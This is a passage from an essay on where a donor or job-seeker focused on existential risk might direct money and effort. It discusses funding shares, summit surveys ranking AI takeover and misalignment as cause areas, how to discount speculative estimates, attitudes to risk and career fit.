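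At least one of these funders gives much less to pandemic defences than to AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave 86% of its 2025 money to AI and 7% to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, projects that wealth from OpenAI and Anthropic could produce about $37 billion a year in new giving, according to the news site TNW. She assumed that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff would pay out a tenth of roughly $370 billion each year. Nobody knows how much of the new giving would go to existential risk.

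Effort within AI is also uneven. In his reply to Hutchinson, MacAskill gave a personal estimate that effective altruists and AI safety researchers devote 10 to 100 times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, to AI safety as to preventing a small group from using AI to seize extreme power. He thought the recent shift of attention towards concentration of power was partly a correction of this imbalance.

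He also reported a survey from a February 2026 summit of people who work on existential risk. He asked them to rank areas for a highly capable person who could work productively on any of them. The combined ranking was:

1. AI-enabled concentration of human power
2. Misaligned, power-seeking AI
3. AI's effects on knowledge, coordination and decision-making, tied with governance after AGI
5. Biological risk
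6. The character of AI systems
7. The wellbeing and rights of AI systems
8. Acausal trade (cooperation between agents who cannot communicate or affect each other)
9. Space governance

Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that they were probably not typical even of the summit's attendees. A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the areas are. The nine areas left out animal advocacy, electoral reform and peace between great powers, which further limits the survey's use to the donor.

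Organisers of the same summit surveyed its attendees, and *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the publishable answers from 59 of them. Of these, 43 wanted more effort on preventing AI-enabled human takeover. On average, respondents also wanted more work on improving the future beyond survival and very slightly less on misaligned AI, though the preference for less work on misalignment came almost entirely from people who expect AGI after 2032. Only 15% chose technical safety research when asked to pick up to three sub-fields that most needed more resources, placing it behind advocacy, policy and relations between China and the United States.

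One critic, Jan, objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their agreement with a set of ideas, and had given them a reading list that promoted work on human takeover. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading much of it. Jan also found the question about resources ambiguous, because some people may have wanted every area to grow while others may have imagined a fixed budget. The survey is decent evidence of what one influential network wants to do next, but it only weakly indicates which work would lower risk most.

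### Estimates that nobody can check

The estimates for animal advocacy rest on much weaker evidence than estimates of a hospital's cost. Greaves and Tarsney call such probabilities "squishy" and would let them shift a sceptical starting assumption only slightly.

Adjusting estimates for how much a donor trusts them can change a ranking. Suppose a careful estimate puts pandemic defences at 9 times the value of a typical project, and a speculative one puts animal advocacy at 16 times. The donor starts by assuming that both projects are typical, with a value of 1, and moves further towards the estimate they trust more. Moving halfway to 9, counting in multiples, gives 3, because 3 × 3 is 9. Moving a quarter of the way to 16 gives 2, because 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 is 16. Pandemic defences now rank first, without any new evidence about either project.

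MacAskill has pointed out that the case against work on values relies on equally rough probabilities. He is right that a low estimate isn't automatically more rigorous than a high one. But most attempts to change the distant future probably have little predictable effect, which is a reason besides caution to start with a low estimate. That estimate should still give some weight to the possibility that this pattern is about to end.

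Some people also dislike risk itself. Clatterbuck distinguishes three attitudes, which have different implications for the donor:

- People who most want to avoid the worst outcomes have a strong reason to prevent extinction. If they think a long future full of suffering would be worse, however, they may have an even stronger reason to work on values.
- People who want to be sure of making a difference will prefer projects that help even if no catastrophe is coming. Air filtration protects people from ordinary infections, for example.
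- People who dislike unknown probabilities will avoid changes to complicated systems such as democracies, and will pay for research that makes the probabilities clearer.

The desire to make a difference personally is the hardest of these to justify when the aim is to help others. If a thousand donors each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a disaster, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. That chance is lost if they all refuse to give because their own gift would probably achieve nothing. Clatterbuck became less sympathetic to this attitude during her research. She also became more averse to unknown probabilities, as she realised how much of the supposed value of existential risk work depended on whether some tiny chance was one in a hundred thousand or one in a billion.

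Research is most valuable where an answer would change the decision. If a study showed that a $1 billion diplomacy programme lowers the chance of war by 0.3 percentage points, the programme would rank above pandemic defences in the earlier comparison. A study that narrowed the estimated reduction from between 0.01 and 1 points to between 0.01 and 0.1 would also be useful, because the donor could then rule out diplomacy unless the other inputs changed.

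### Splitting the money and choosing a job

A donor who values several kinds of work need not fund all of them. If returns are logarithmic, the total money from all donors is best divided in proportion to the benefit of doubling the work in each field. If doubling work on AI alignment is worth three times as much as doubling work on AI-enabled concentration of power, the ideal split is three to one. If the actual split is 32 to 1, in the middle of MacAskill's range, the next dollar does about 11 times as much good on concentration of power, even though alignment should get three-quarters of the total.

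A small donor can hardly change that split, so they do the most good in expectation by giving everything to the field furthest below its ideal share. Dividing $1,000 among three fields mostly gives the donor peace of mind. A donor with $1 billion has more reason to divide it, because the first few hundred million could use up the best opportunities in a small field. Large donors can also learn by funding several approaches. Greaves and Tarsney think the value of information favours testing many promising strategies, even if one initially looks much better than the rest.

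According to *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, Rethink Priorities has launched a Cross-Cause Fund that pools donations and divides them among funds for global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. This suits donors who would rather have someone else do the work of choosing, but someone who has already decided between direct and indirect work may not want that mixture.

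Advice about where to work can differ from advice about where to give, because people are better suited to some jobs than others. 80,000 Hours treats a career's impact as roughly the product of how pressing an issue is and how much the person can contribute to it. Suppose pandemic defences are twice as pressing as diplomacy, as in the middle estimates above. Someone who speaks fluent Mandarin and would be five times as effective in diplomacy as in pandemic defences should become a diplomat, because they would do two and a half times as much good. They could still donate to pandemic defences, since money does as much good there whoever earned it.

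Attendees at the 2026 summit broadly agreed that a shortage of talent, rather than funding, was holding AI safety back. One respondent particularly wanted experienced people who could found and lead organisations. If they are right, a good manager could contribute more by joining a new group than by staying in a well-paid job and donating to the group, especially as the large funders expand.

Forethought thinks work on improving the future suits people who have broad research skills, take unusual ethical questions seriously and can tolerate an unsettled field. It also admits that newcomers often find it hard to contribute anything useful yet. It suggests that many people build skills or savings now and enter the field later, and that many others will do more good in the better-developed parts of existential risk reduction. One drawback of waiting is that AI may advance quickly in the meantime.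 The median respondent among the 59 thought there was an even chance that AI would be able to automate more than 90% of jobs by 2033. A student who starts a six-year doctorate in 2027 would finish in 2033, while an experienced civil servant could move to a pandemic agency within months.
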